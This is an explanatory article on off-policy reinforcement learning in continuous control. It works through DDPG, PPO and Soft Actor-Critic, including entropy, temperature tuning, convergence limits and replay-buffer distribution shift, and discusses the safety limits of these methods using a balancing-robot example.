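# Off-policy reinforcement learning in continuous control and the safety of Soft Actor-Critic policies

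## Continuous control, off-policy learning and what "safe" means here

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score for each one, and adjusts itself to raise its total. Continuous control applies this to machines whose commands are real numbers, such as the torque of a motor or the angle of a steering wheel. *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) introduced one of the field's best-known algorithms, also called Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), which learns from stored experience and adds a bonus for varied behaviour. Most of its other parts, and many of its safety problems, come from older methods.

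A small robot that balances on two wheels can illustrate the basic terms. Its controller picks a motor torque fifty times a second, at any value from -1 (full power backwards) to 1 (full power forwards). The robot fails when its body tips more than 20 degrees from upright.

The *state* is what the controller reads at each step, here the tilt angle, its rate of change and the speed of the wheels. It has to contain enough to predict what happens next. A single camera image would not be enough, because it shows the tilt but not the rate of tilting. *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues, 2015) addressed this problem when training controllers from images by giving the networks three successive frames at a time. The *action* is the torque. The *reward* is a number the designer assigns to each step, such as one point for every step on which the robot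 is still up and zero once it has fallen. The fall ends the attempt, which is called an *episode*. Similarly, Lillicrap and colleagues ended an episode for their simulated two-legged walker, and gave it a negative reward, when its torso angle or height went beyond a set threshold.

A *policy* is the rule that maps each state to an action, or to a probability distribution over actions. The *return* is the sum of future rewards, in which a *discount factor* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 shrinks the later ones:

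$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a robot that never falls has a return of 100, and one that falls after 160 steps has a return of about 80. Discounting keeps the sum finite over an endless run, but it also gives distant accidents little weight. A fall that is certain to happen 500 steps (ten seconds) from now lowers the return only from 100 to 99.3.

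The *Q-function* $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the return to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy $\pi$ from then on. It obeys a recursive relation, the Bellman equation:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma\, Q^\pi(s',a') \,\right]$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the action the policy takes there. The value of an action is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of continuing from $s'$.

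Training uses this equation one step at a time. Suppose the robot leans 5 degrees forward, the controller applies a torque of 0.4, the robot earns its one point and the lean shrinks to 4 degrees. The *critic*, a neural network that estimates Q, currently gives 75 for the original state and torque, and 80 for the new state with the torque the policy would choose there. The target for the old estimate is $1 + 0.99 \times 80 = 80.2$, so the update moves the 75 part of the way to 80.2. If the robot had tipped past 20 degrees instead, the target would have been 0. The 80 is also an estimate, and training one estimate towards another is called *bootstrapping*. It lets the critic learn from single steps without waiting for the end of an episode.

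### Choosing among infinitely many torques

Given a good Q-function, the best action in any state is the one with the highest Q-value. That action is easy to find when there are only a few to compare. The Deep Q-Network (DQN), the algorithm that learned to play Atari games from pixels, has one output per possible action and chooses the action with the largest output. The games offered between 4 and 18 actions, according to Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*. A continuous torque would require infinitely many outputs, as *Reward Machines* (2020) points out.

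One could divide the torque range into discrete levels. For the balancing robot, which has a single motor, 21 levels might be enough. With more joints, however, the number of combinations grows exponentially. Lillicrap and colleagues give the example of an arm with seven joints, where even the coarsest choice of three settings per joint gives $3^7 = 2187$ combinations. With 21 settings per joint, there would be about 1.8 billion. One could instead run an optimiser over the critic at every time step to find the best torque, but they judged this too slow to be practical with large networks.

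Their way out was to train a second network, the *actor*, whose output is the action. The actor, written $\mu_\theta(s)$ with weights $\theta$, improves by following the slope of the critic:

$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \mathbb{E}\left[\, \nabla_a Q(s,a)\big|_{a=\mu_\theta(s)} \; \nabla_\theta\, \mu_\theta(s) \,\right]$$

The first factor is the change in predicted return for a small change in torque. The second is the change in torque for a small change in the actor's weights. If the actor outputs 0.40 at a forward lean of 5 degrees, and the critic's estimate rises with more torque, the update shifts the weights so that the actor next outputs perhaps 0.41 at that lean. Training spreads the search for a good torque over many thousands of updates, so the running controller needs only one pass through a small network. However, the actor follows the critic's gradient even where that gradient is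 wrong.

The full algorithm, Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), is the direct predecessor of SAC. The actor outputs a single torque for each state, and random noise is added to that torque for exploration. Lillicrap and colleagues used noise that drifts slowly from step to step, because a machine with inertia barely responds to a push that immediately reverses. A *replay buffer* stores the latest million transitions (state, action, reward, next state), and at every time step the algorithm draws 64 at random to update both networks. Random draws break up runs of neighbouring transitions, whose strong resemblance disrupts neural network training.

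The remaining ingredient deals with a circularity in bootstrapping. The critic supplies its own targets, so every update also moves the thing it is aiming at, and the estimates can run away. DDPG therefore computes targets from slow-moving copies of the actor and the critic, the *target networks*, which after each update take on a small fraction $\tau$ of the new weights:

$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\theta + (1-\tau)\theta'$$

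With $\tau = 0.001$, as in the original DDPG paper, a target network needs about 700 updates to close half the gap to a critic that has stopped changing. Lillicrap and colleagues found that learning was very poor in many of their environments without target networks. *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026), on a simulated underwater vehicle that follows pipelines, still describes DDPG with the same buffer and target networks, but with a larger $\tau$ of 0.005 and plain Gaussian noise.

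DDPG learned good policies on many of the more than twenty simulated tasks it was tested on, within 2.5 million steps of experience on nearly all of them, but its results varied a great deal between runs. Scores were scaled so that random actions score 0 and a planner with full access to the simulated physics scores 1. On a task where a seven-jointed arm hits a ball with a hockey stick, five runs averaged 0.303 and the best scored 1.735. In a car-racing game, some runs produced a policy that could complete a circuit and others never produced a sensible one. Haarnoja and colleagues, who set out to fix this, call DDPG notoriously hard to use because small changes in its settings can ruin its performance.

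### What to do with old data

DDPG is an *off-policy* method, which means it improves the current policy with data that other policies collected, mostly its own earlier versions. The Bellman equation permits this. A stored transition contains the robot's state, the torque applied, the reward and the next state. Given the state and torque, the reward and next state don't depend on why the controller chose that torque. Only the next action $a'$ in the target depends on the policy, and the algorithm computes it from the current actor each time it samples the transition. In the original set-up, with a full buffer, each transition contributes to an average of 64 updates before newer data replace it.

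*On-policy* methods discard data much sooner. The standard example is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017). *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) describes it as one of the most popular methods of its kind. PPO runs the current policy for a batch of steps and estimates each action's *advantage*, roughly how much better it turned out than the policy's average from that state. It then makes the better actions more probable and the worse ones less probable. These estimates describe the policy that collected the batch, so they become less accurate as the policy changes. PPO therefore makes only a few passes over the batch before discarding it and collecting another.

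Even a few passes over the same data can damage a policy. PPO limits this by tracking the ratio between the new and old probability of each action and, in the usual setting, removing any gain from pushing that ratio outside the range 0.8 to 1.2. If a torque near 0.4 worked well, one round of updates gains nothing from making it more than 20 per cent more likely. Schulman and colleagues tested this clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping and -0.39 without it. The negative average was due to one task, where updates without clipping produced a policy far worse than the initial one.

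On-policy learning is more stable than off-policy learning but needs more data. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) note in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* that on-policy methods need new samples for nearly every update, and that harder tasks require more samples. This may hardly matter in a fast simulator, but it matters a lot on a physical robot, where 2.5 million steps at fifty per second take about fourteen hours of balancing, plus the time spent setting the robot upright again. Off-policy learning learns more from each hour by reusing data, but it is less stable because the combination of reused data, bootstrapping and neural networks carries no guarantee of convergence. Old data can also make the critic's estimates inaccurate for actions that the buffer barely covers.

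### Three questions about safety

For the balancing robot, "safe" seems to mean that the tilt stays under 20 degrees. A control engineer would write that limit as a constraint, separate from the objective, which is how Schoellig and colleagues set up the general problem. DDPG and PPO in their basic form have only the reward, so training trades off the penalty for a fall against all the other rewards available. Both methods are model-free, meaning that they build no model of the machine's dynamics. In their comparison of methods, Schoellig and colleagues list the closed-loop guarantees of model-free reinforcement learning as "none intrinsic".

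It also matters when the robot falls and under what conditions. It can do harm while it is learning, when the finished policy runs in the conditions it trained in, and when those conditions change. A policy can do little harm in one of these cases and a lot in the others, and a high average return, the usual measure of success, doesn't show how much harm it does in any of them.

Harm during learning is almost unavoidable without added safety mechanisms, because exploration means taking actions whose results nobody can yet predict. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) points out that common exploration strategies choose actions at random or treat the unknown as promising, without trying to avoid danger. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the stronger claim that when the dynamics are uncertain, every interaction is exploratory and may end in catastrophe.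 The balancing robot's actor initially outputs values near zero, with noise added, and the robot falls repeatedly. The critic uses those falls to learn how much falling reduces the expected return.

Published scores mostly leave out how a policy behaves while it is still learning. Lillicrap and colleagues tested their policies at intervals with the exploration noise switched off, and Schulman and colleagues scored each robot-control run on its last 100 episodes. The choice of episodes can change which algorithm scores best. Schulman and colleagues also compared PPO with two other algorithms on 49 Atari games. PPO won 30 games when they averaged scores over all of training, but on the last 100 episodes it won only 19 and ACER won 28. Even the average over all of training measures only points, so a designer who wants to know how often the robot fell has to count the falls separately.

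Even after training, in familiar conditions, maximising average return can favour a policy that sometimes falls. Suppose each test lasts 1,000 steps and the reward is one point for each step upright, minus a little for motor effort, which was also penalised in all the physical control tasks of Lillicrap and colleagues. A gentle policy loses 0.002 points a step to effort but falls halfway through one test in every hundred. A more vigorous one loses 0.01 points a step and never falls. The gentle policy scores higher on average, with 993 points to the vigorous policy's 990. A larger penalty for falling would reverse the order in this case, but the right size depends on how often falls happen, which nobody knows beforehand. Amodei and colleagues describe other objectives, which optimise the worst case, cap the probability of a very bad outcome, or penalise variance. When they wrote, these methods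 were still untested with deep neural networks.

Fitting a heavier battery to the robot or putting it on a wet floor can give the policy inputs that no longer resemble its training data. Amodei and colleagues want a learned system in this situation to still perform well often, and to detect when it is performing badly so that it can act cautiously or call for help. A DDPG actor can't detect this. It turns any three numbers into a torque, and nothing in the output shows whether the state resembles those in the buffer. The average return measured before such a change doesn't measure performance after it.

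Efforts to reduce one kind of harm can contribute to another. The usual way to protect a robot's hardware is to train in a simulator, where falls do no damage. Amodei and colleagues recommend this, though they expect that some real-world exploration will always be necessary. But a policy trained in simulation faces changed conditions as soon as it runs on the real robot, because no simulator exactly reproduces the robot's friction, delays and sensor noise.

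## How Soft Actor-Critic works

DDPG explores by adding noise to the actor's output, whereas Soft Actor-Critic makes the randomness part of the policy. Its actor outputs a probability distribution over torques, the controller draws one at random, and the training objective favours wider distributions. Haarnoja and colleagues derived the algorithm in 2018 and revised it in a second paper later that year. *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Kleuker, Ponse and colleagues, 2026) reports that modern implementations follow the revision.

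### Reward plus entropy

The entropy of a policy in a state is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability density:

$$\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot|s)) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[-\log \pi(a|s)\right]$$

If the balancing robot's controller draws its torque evenly from the full range from -1 to 1, the density is 0.5 and the entropy is 0.69. If it draws evenly from a band only 0.1 wide, the density is 10 and the entropy is -2.3. For real-valued actions, entropy can therefore be negative, and it has no lower limit.

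SAC adds this quantity to the reward at every step:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \left(r_t + \alpha\, \mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot|s_t))\right)\right]$$

The temperature $\alpha$ sets how much reward a unit of entropy is worth. At $\alpha = 0.2$, one unit of entropy is worth 0.2 points of reward. When the robot stands nearly upright, many torques keep it up, so a wide distribution loses almost no reward. At a lean of 18 degrees, only a strong corrective torque prevents a fall, so a wide distribution would put all the later reward at risk. The optimal policy is therefore wide in the first state and narrow in the second. As $\alpha$ goes to zero, the objective becomes ordinary return.

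In SAC, the scale of the reward affects the policy. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the policy as halving the temperature, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning it leaves the best policy unchanged.

Many earlier actor-critic methods also used entropy, but only as a regulariser in the actor's update. SAC also includes entropy in the return, so a state has a higher value if the policy can act randomly there and afterwards without losing much reward. Haarnoja and colleagues expected this to improve exploration and, based on earlier work, robustness.

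### Soft values and the policy step

The new objective needs new value functions. The soft value of a state is the expected Q-value of the policy's action there plus the entropy bonus for choosing it:

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[Q(s,a) - \alpha \log \pi(a|s)\right]$$

The soft Q-value is the immediate reward plus the discounted soft value of the next state:

$$Q(s,a) = r + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[V(s')\right]$$

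Substituting one equation into the other gives the soft Bellman backup, which differs from the ordinary Bellman equation only in the term $-\alpha \log \pi(a'|s')$ at the next state. $Q(s,a)$ doesn't include the entropy of the current choice, because the action $a$ is already given. That entropy is included when the policy is improved, as *Mind Your Entropy* (2025) points out. Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gets this wrong by starting the entropy sum at the current action, which contradicts the backup printed a few lines later.

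To improve the policy, SAC looks in each state for the distribution that maximises $\mathbb{E}[Q(s,a) - \alpha\log\pi(a|s)]$. With no restriction on its shape, the answer is a *Boltzmann distribution*, in which the probability of an action grows exponentially with its Q-value:

$$\pi^*(a|s) = \frac{\exp(Q(s,a)/\alpha)}{Z(s)}$$

The constant $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the controller had only three torques to choose from, with soft Q-values of 10, 9.8 and 9. At $\alpha = 0.2$, it should choose them with probabilities of 0.73, 0.27 and 0.005. At $\alpha = 1$, the probabilities would be 0.46, 0.37 and 0.17, and at $\alpha = 0.02$, the best torque would have a probability above 0.9999.

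For a real-valued torque, if Q falls off around the best torque $a^*$ like $\tfrac{1}{2}k(a-a^*)^2$, the same formula, $\exp(Q/\alpha)$, gives a bell curve with standard deviation $\sqrt{\alpha/k}$. Near upright, a torque error of 0.2 might lower Q by 0.1 points, so $k = 5$ and, with $\alpha = 0.2$, the standard deviation is 0.2. Close to the tipping limit, the same error might lower Q by 8 points, so $k = 400$ and the standard deviation shrinks to about 0.02.

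The difficulty with continuous actions is $Z(s)$. It becomes an integral over all possible actions, which Blumenthal, Claussen and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics*, describe as potentially intractable when the actions have many dimensions. SAC avoids computing it by restricting the actor to a family of distributions $\Pi$ that are easy to sample from, and by using the identity

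$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[Q(s,a) - \alpha\log\pi(a|s)\right] = \alpha\log Z(s) - \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\pi(\cdot|s)\,\Big\|\,\frac{\exp(Q(s,\cdot)/\alpha)}{Z(s)}\right)$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero only when they are identical. Since $Z(s)$ doesn't depend on the new policy, maximising the left side also minimises the divergence. The policy step therefore projects $\exp(Q/\alpha)$ onto the family $\Pi$ without computing $Z$.

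The critic doesn't need to compute the integral either. In the three-torque example, $Q - \alpha\log\pi$ equals $\alpha\log Z$, or 10.064, for every torque. If the actor matched the Boltzmann distribution perfectly, a single sampled action would give the soft value without sampling error. Blumenthal and colleagues give this argument for why SAC can use just one sampled action per target. A real actor only approximates the distribution, so its samples have some error.

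### The convergence theorem

Haarnoja and colleagues first analysed an idealised procedure called *soft policy iteration*. It computes the soft Q-function of the current policy exactly, projects $\exp(Q/\alpha)$ onto $\Pi$ in every state, and repeats. Their theorem is that, from any starting policy in $\Pi$, this converges to a policy $\pi^*$ with

$$Q^{\pi^*}(s,a) \geq Q^{\pi}(s,a) \quad \text{for every } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and every } (s,a)$$

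The theorem assumes a tabular setting, in which every state-action pair has its own entry, and a finite set of actions.

The proof has three steps. First, for a fixed policy, the entropy bonus can be treated as part of the reward, so the standard convergence result for the Bellman equation applies. Second, the projection can't make the policy worse over one step, because the old policy is in $\Pi$ and could have been chosen again. Applying the Bellman equation repeatedly extends this one-step comparison to $Q^{\pi_{\text{new}}} \geq Q^{\pi_{\text{old}}}$ for every state and action. Third, the Q-values never fall and have an upper bound, so they converge, and at the limit no other policy in $\Pi$ can do better.

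The finite set of actions keeps the entropy bonus bounded. With $n$ actions, entropy lies between 0 and $\log n$, but for a real-valued torque it can fall without limit. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the balancing robot, even without a neural network. Where the theorem does hold, it guarantees only the best soft value within $\Pi$, so the final policy need not have the highest return or the fewest falls.

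Neural networks remove the rest of the guarantee. Correcting one entry in a table doesn't change the others, but an update that raises a network's estimate at a lean of 5 degrees also shifts its estimates at 6 and 15 degrees. SAC also makes only one gradient update to the critics and one to the actor at a time, without completing either step, so the actor follows a Q-function that is only partly learned. The proof that each new policy is at least as good as the last assumes the exact Q-function, and an update based on an inexact one can make the policy worse.

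The original paper's claim that "our method converges to the optimal policy from a given policy class" thus applies to soft policy iteration, and Haarnoja and colleagues present the deep-learning version as a practical approximation. Blumenthal and colleagues note that convergence guarantees don't generally hold when neural networks are used. They cite the large gap between learned solutions and the known optimal control even on mountain car, a simple benchmark in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. Bista similarly writes that SAC's stabilising techniques reduce instability but can't rule it out.

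### The squashed Gaussian policy

The usual family $\Pi$ consists of Gaussian distributions squeezed into the motor's range. *D2 Actor Critic* (2025) calls this the most common action distribution in continuous control. For each state, the actor network outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for every action dimension. The controller then draws a noise value $\epsilon$ from a standard Gaussian and computes

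$$u = \mu + \sigma\epsilon, \qquad a = \tanh(u)$$

The tanh function is nearly a straight line around zero and levels off at -1 and 1, so every torque lies within the limits. This puts a hard limit only on the command, not on the robot's tilt.

Squashing changes the probability density, because tanh packs a wide range of large $u$ values into a thin strip near the limits. The log-probability of the action needs a correction for this, with one term per action dimension $i$:

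$$\log\pi(a|s) = \log\mathcal{N}(u;\mu,\sigma^2) - \sum_i \log\left(1-\tanh^2(u_i)\right)$$

If $\mu = 0.5$, $\sigma = 0.3$ and the noise value is 0.8, then $u$ is 0.74 and the torque is 0.63. The Gaussian log-density is -0.03 and the correction adds 0.50, which gives a log-probability of 0.47. At $u = 2$, where the torque is 0.96, the correction would be 2.65.

Bista lists a missing correction among the most common errors in SAC code. Code without it still runs, but it optimises the wrong entropy and can produce unstable policies or poor exploration. Bista's code also keeps $\log\sigma$ between -20 and 2 so that the distribution can't become numerically degenerate.

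A Gaussian has a single peak, so a Gaussian actor loses some of the theoretical benefit of the maximum entropy objective. Haarnoja and colleagues claim that one advantage of this objective is that a policy can give equal probability to several equally good actions. Suppose a car can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right. The Boltzmann distribution would have two peaks, but a Gaussian actor generally has to settle on one side or give some probability to driving straight at the obstacle. Haarnoja and colleagues note that SAC also works with more flexible distributions that can have several peaks.

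### One training iteration

The revised algorithm has five networks: an actor, two critics and a slowly updated target copy of each critic. It also stores the temperature and a replay buffer. In the simulated tests, the actor and critics had two hidden layers of 256 units, and the algorithm made one update per environment step.

**Act and store.** The controller draws a torque from the actor's distribution and applies it without adding noise. It then stores the transition in a replay buffer the same size as DDPG's. In Bista's version, each transition also includes a flag $d$, which is 1 if the episode ended there and 0 otherwise.

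The algorithm samples a random batch of 256 transitions, four times as many as the original DDPG, so it reuses each transition four times as often.

**Compute the target.** For each transition, the current actor draws a fresh action $a'$ at the next state. Both target critics, written $Q'_1$ and $Q'_2$, evaluate it, and the algorithm keeps the smaller value to counter overestimation. This gives an estimate $\hat V$ of the next state's soft value, and from it the target $y$:

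$$\hat V = \min\{Q'_1(s',a'),\, Q'_2(s',a')\} - \alpha\log\pi(a'|s'), \qquad y = r + (1-d)\,\gamma\,\hat V$$

Suppose the reward is 1, the discount factor is 0.99, the two target critics give 10 and 9, the temperature is 0.2 and the log-probability of the new action is -1. The smaller estimate is 9, and the entropy term adds $0.2 \times 1 = 0.2$:

$$y = 1 + 0.99 \times (9 + 0.2) = 10.108$$

A more likely action gives a lower target. If its log-probability were 2, the entropy term would subtract 0.4 and the target would be 9.514. If the episode had ended, the target would be the reward alone.

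**Update the critics.** Each critic takes a gradient step to reduce the squared difference between its estimate and $y$, which stays fixed during the step. If the critics currently give 9.5 and 10.4 for the stored state and torque, both estimates move towards 10.108.

The actor will use these estimates only to compare torques, so adding the same number to the Q-values of every torque in a state does not affect its update. Kleuker and colleagues note that the differences between actions can be small compared with the value itself, which makes them hard for a network to learn. For the balancing robot, an error of only 1 per cent in Q-values near 80 could shift the estimated difference between two torques by 0.8 points. At a temperature of 0.2, this changes the ratio of their ideal probabilities by a factor of $e^4$, or about 55. Kleuker and colleagues tested critics that learn the differences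 directly, on fourteen tasks and with many random settings, but found no improvement in return or in robustness to the settings.

**Update the actor.** The actor's loss is the policy step from above with its sign reversed, averaged over the states in the batch:

$$J_\pi = \mathbb{E}_{s,\epsilon}\left[\alpha\log\pi(a|s) - \min_{i=1,2} Q_{\theta_i}(s,a)\right], \qquad a = \tanh(\mu(s)+\sigma(s)\epsilon)$$

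The algorithm uses the *reparameterization trick* to compute the gradient of this loss with respect to the actor's weights, even though the action is random. It draws $\epsilon$ first and treats it as a constant, which makes the action a differentiable function of $\mu$ and $\sigma$. The algorithm can then backpropagate the critic's gradient through the action to the actor's weights, as DDPG does. Policy-gradient methods usually raise or lower the log-probability of each sampled action according to its score instead, without differentiating the critic. Haarnoja and colleagues chose reparameterization because its gradient estimates vary less.

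In the earlier example, $\epsilon$ was 0.8 and the torque was 0.63. If the best torque is 0.5, the critic's slope at 0.63 is negative. The update lowers both $\mu$ and $\sigma$, since either change would have brought this torque closer to 0.5. A draw below 0.5 would raise $\mu$ and again lower $\sigma$. Over many draws, the critic's term narrows the distribution around the best torque, while the entropy term widens it. The two balance at a width close to the $\sqrt{\alpha/k}$ derived above.

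**Adjust the temperature and update the target networks.** The algorithm raises $\alpha$ if the policy's average entropy is below a chosen target and lowers it if the entropy is above. It then updates the target critics as DDPG does, but with $\tau = 0.005$ instead of 0.001. SAC does not keep a target copy of the actor.

### Setting the temperature

The original version did not adjust the temperature $\alpha$ automatically. Haarnoja and colleagues fixed $\alpha$ at 1 and multiplied the rewards by a constant, which has the same effect as changing $\alpha$. They found that results depended heavily on this constant. On a simulated four-legged robot called Ant, small rewards left the policy almost uniformly random and unable to exploit the reward. With large rewards, the policy learned quickly at first, then became nearly deterministic and got stuck in a poor solution because it explored too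 little. The best constant differed between tasks, and it was the only setting they had to tune for each one.

A fixed temperature is also awkward within a single task, because the size of the rewards changes as the policy improves. In the revision, Haarnoja and colleagues therefore let the designer choose an amount of entropy and had the algorithm find the temperature that produces it. The problem becomes one of maximising return under a constraint:

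$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[-\log\pi(a_t|s_t)\right] \geq \bar{\mathcal{H}} \;\text{ for every } t$$

The standard way to handle such a constraint is to give it a price, called a Lagrange multiplier, and to adjust the price until the constraint holds. Here the price is $\alpha$. Its loss is

$$J(\alpha) = \mathbb{E}\left[-\alpha\log\pi(a|s) - \alpha\bar{\mathcal{H}}\right]$$

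and the slope of this loss is the current average entropy minus the target $\bar{\mathcal{H}}$. If the average entropy is -0.4 and the target is -1, the slope is 0.6. The update then lowers $\alpha$, which lets the actor narrow its distribution. The constraint sets only a minimum, but Haarnoja and colleagues expected the entropy to settle at that minimum, because the highest return in a fully observed task comes from a policy with no randomness at all. Theory supports this kind of adjustment only for convex problems. Neural networks don't meet that condition, though the authors found that the method still worked in practice.

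The constraint applies to the entropy averaged over states. Haarnoja and colleagues wanted the policy to explore where the best action is uncertain and to be more deterministic where one action is clearly better. They therefore rejected keeping the entropy close to the target in all situations, which is how *Mind Your Entropy* describes the mechanism. The average doesn't show how widely the torques vary in a particular state, such as a lean of 18 degrees. Bista's code also takes this average over states drawn from the replay buffer, many of which the current policy may no longer visit.

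The usual entropy target is -1 per action dimension, which gives -1 for the balancing robot and -6 for a robot with six motors. A Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ has an entropy of $1.42 + \log\sigma$ per dimension. Ignoring the squashing, setting this to -1 gives $\sigma \approx 0.09$. On a torque scale from -1 to 1, about 95 per cent of the draws would lie within 0.18 of the mean. Because the target applies to the average over states, a policy could also meet it with a standard deviation of 0.27 in half of its states and 0.03 in the other half.

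At this target, the entropy bonus is negative on average. With the temperature $\alpha = 0.2$, each step the robot stays up earns 1 point and loses 0.2, so the soft Q-value of a robot that never falls is about 80, although its return is 100. If $\alpha$ went above 1 while the entropy stayed at -1, every further step upright would lower the total, so falling early would score better than balancing. The rewards for staying up therefore need to be large compared with $\alpha$, which changes during training.

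Bista calls the usual entropy target of -1 per action dimension a starting point, "not a law", and suggests a more conservative one where safety is critical. Recent papers use different targets. *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* (2026) keeps -1 per dimension. *Information-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Gas Source Localization using sUAS* (2026), on small drones that search for gas leaks, uses -0.5, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.15. *SCQ* (2026) derives its target from a standard deviation of 0.1 before squashing, using its own bounded measure of entropy.

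Training for the gas-leak drones and the pipeline-following vehicle of *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* also uses a lower limit on the temperature, 0.018 for the vehicle, so the policy still gets some reward for randomness when its entropy is above the target.

### The simulated tests of 2018

Haarnoja and colleagues compared SAC with DDPG, PPO, soft Q-learning (an earlier maximum-entropy method) and Twin Delayed Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (TD3), an improved form of DDPG from the same year as SAC. They used six simulated robots, from a one-legged hopper with 3 action dimensions to a humanoid with 21. They trained each algorithm five times with different random seeds and ran one test episode after every 1,000 steps of experience.

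In the test episodes, SAC used its mean action, and DDPG and PPO ran without exploration noise. Like DDPG's original scores, the published comparison therefore doesn't show how each policy behaved while it was learning. In a separate check on Ant, SAC's mean action generally received more reward than the randomly sampled actions used during training.

SAC did about as well as the other algorithms on the easier tasks and much better on the harder ones, in both learning speed and final return. DDPG made no progress on Ant or either humanoid. PPO learned more slowly than SAC, which the authors attribute to the large batches it needs on complex tasks. Five seeds are few for algorithms whose results vary so much between runs. SAC also used a reward scale tuned for each task: 5 for the four simpler robots, 20 for the 17-dimensional humanoid and 10 for the 21-dimensional one.

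Haarnoja and colleagues also tested a version of SAC with a deterministic policy, fixed exploration noise and no entropy terms. It was essentially DDPG with two critics and a different way of updating the target networks. This version learned all six tasks and matched the full SAC on five of them, including two on which DDPG had failed. Most of SAC's advantage over DDPG on those two tasks must therefore have come from something other than entropy. On the 21-dimensional humanoid, however, the full SAC learned fastest, and its five runs varied far less than those of the deterministic version.

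Haarnoja and colleagues made two main changes to the algorithm in the second paper, which also reports trials on real robots. They removed the separate network for the soft value $V(s)$, which had supplied the critics' targets, because they found that the critics and the actor already determine $V$. They also replaced the tuned reward scale with the automatic temperature. On the simulated tasks, they compared this version with one that used a fixed temperature tuned for each task. The automatic version worked well on all of them with the same rule for the target entropy, -1 per action dimension, and they concluded that it effectively removes the need to tune the temperature by hand.

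## Learning from replayed data and the distribution shift it brings

In all the simulated tests of 2018, SAC kept adding new experience to its replay buffer while it learned from the old. Most of each batch came from earlier policies, but the latest policy always contributed some of the data. Although an off-policy method doesn't in principle need this steady supply of new data, SAC and its relatives often fail without it.

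### Why the one-step target needs no correction

Suppose the buffer contains a transition in which an early policy applied a torque of 0.4 at a lean of 5 degrees, and the lean shrank to 4 degrees. SAC's one-step target takes only the reward and the 4-degree lean from the buffer and draws the next torque from the current actor, so the target doesn't depend on how likely the early policy was to choose 0.4.

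A two-step target loses this property. Leaving out the entropy terms, it adds up two stored rewards before it uses $Q'$, the smaller of the two target critics' estimates:

$$y^{(2)} = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 Q'(s_{t+2},a')$$

The second reward and the state after it depend on the torque $a_{t+1}$, which the old policy chose. If that policy pushed the wrong way at the 4-degree lean and the robot fell, the two-step target would count the fall against the original torque of 0.4, even if the current policy would have caught the robot. In their lecture slides *Off-policy Methods with Approximation*, Zhang and Stone show the same contrast for Expected Sarsa, a simpler method that needs a correction only in its multi-step version.

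The standard correction is an *importance weight*, the ratio between the probabilities that the current policy $\pi$ and the old policy $\mu$ give to the stored action:

$$\rho = \frac{\pi(a_{t+1}|s_{t+1})}{\mu(a_{t+1}|s_{t+1})}$$

A target over $n$ steps is weighted by the product of $n-1$ such ratios. The weights average 1, but with many motors a few very large weights can dominate a batch. Suppose both policies are Gaussian with the same width, and their means differ by half a standard deviation for every motor. For a two-step target, which needs only one ratio, the mean square of the weight is then $e^{0.25d}$ for $d$ motors. Dividing the batch size by this number gives roughly how many equally weighted samples the batch is equivalent to. A batch of 256 is equivalent to about 199 samples with one motor, 57 with six, and less than one with 29.

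In *FlashSAC*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot with 29 joints using a faster variant of SAC. They consider importance weights impractical in such large action spaces. In *Off-Policy Correction for Actor-Critic Methods without Importance Sampling*, Saglam, Cicek and colleagues (2022) write that a long product of weights can also shrink towards zero, which removes the learning signal, and that a deterministic policy like DDPG's has no action probabilities to divide. Their alternative scores the similarity between the old and current policies from 0 to 1 and multiplies the actor and critic losses by that score.

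### Three mismatches between the buffer and the policy

Even with a valid target for every stored transition, the critic can be inaccurate for the current policy. One reason is that the policy may visit different states from those that are common in the buffer. The critic's loss is an average over the buffer, so each state is weighted by how often it occurs there. Early in training, the buffer consists mostly of falls, with many leans between 10 and 20 degrees. A policy that has just learned to balance spends nearly all its time within 2 degrees of upright, where the critic has had little training data. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, point out that this mismatch can make the value estimates poor even when the buffer contains enough data. One could give more weight to transitions that the current policy is likely to produce,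 but this doesn't help if the buffer contains none of them.

In *Off-Policy Policy Gradient Algorithms by Constraining the State Distribution Shift*, Islam, Teru and colleagues (2019) tested the effect of old data by training DDPG only on transitions that were at least a set number of episodes old. Averaged over ten runs, longer delays led to worse policies. They also tried the opposite, keeping only a window of recent episodes, and found that the newest data were often the most useful. They still concluded that the buffer has to cover a wide range of states. The first test doesn't isolate the effect of the states, because the delay also withholds the results of the current policy's own actions.

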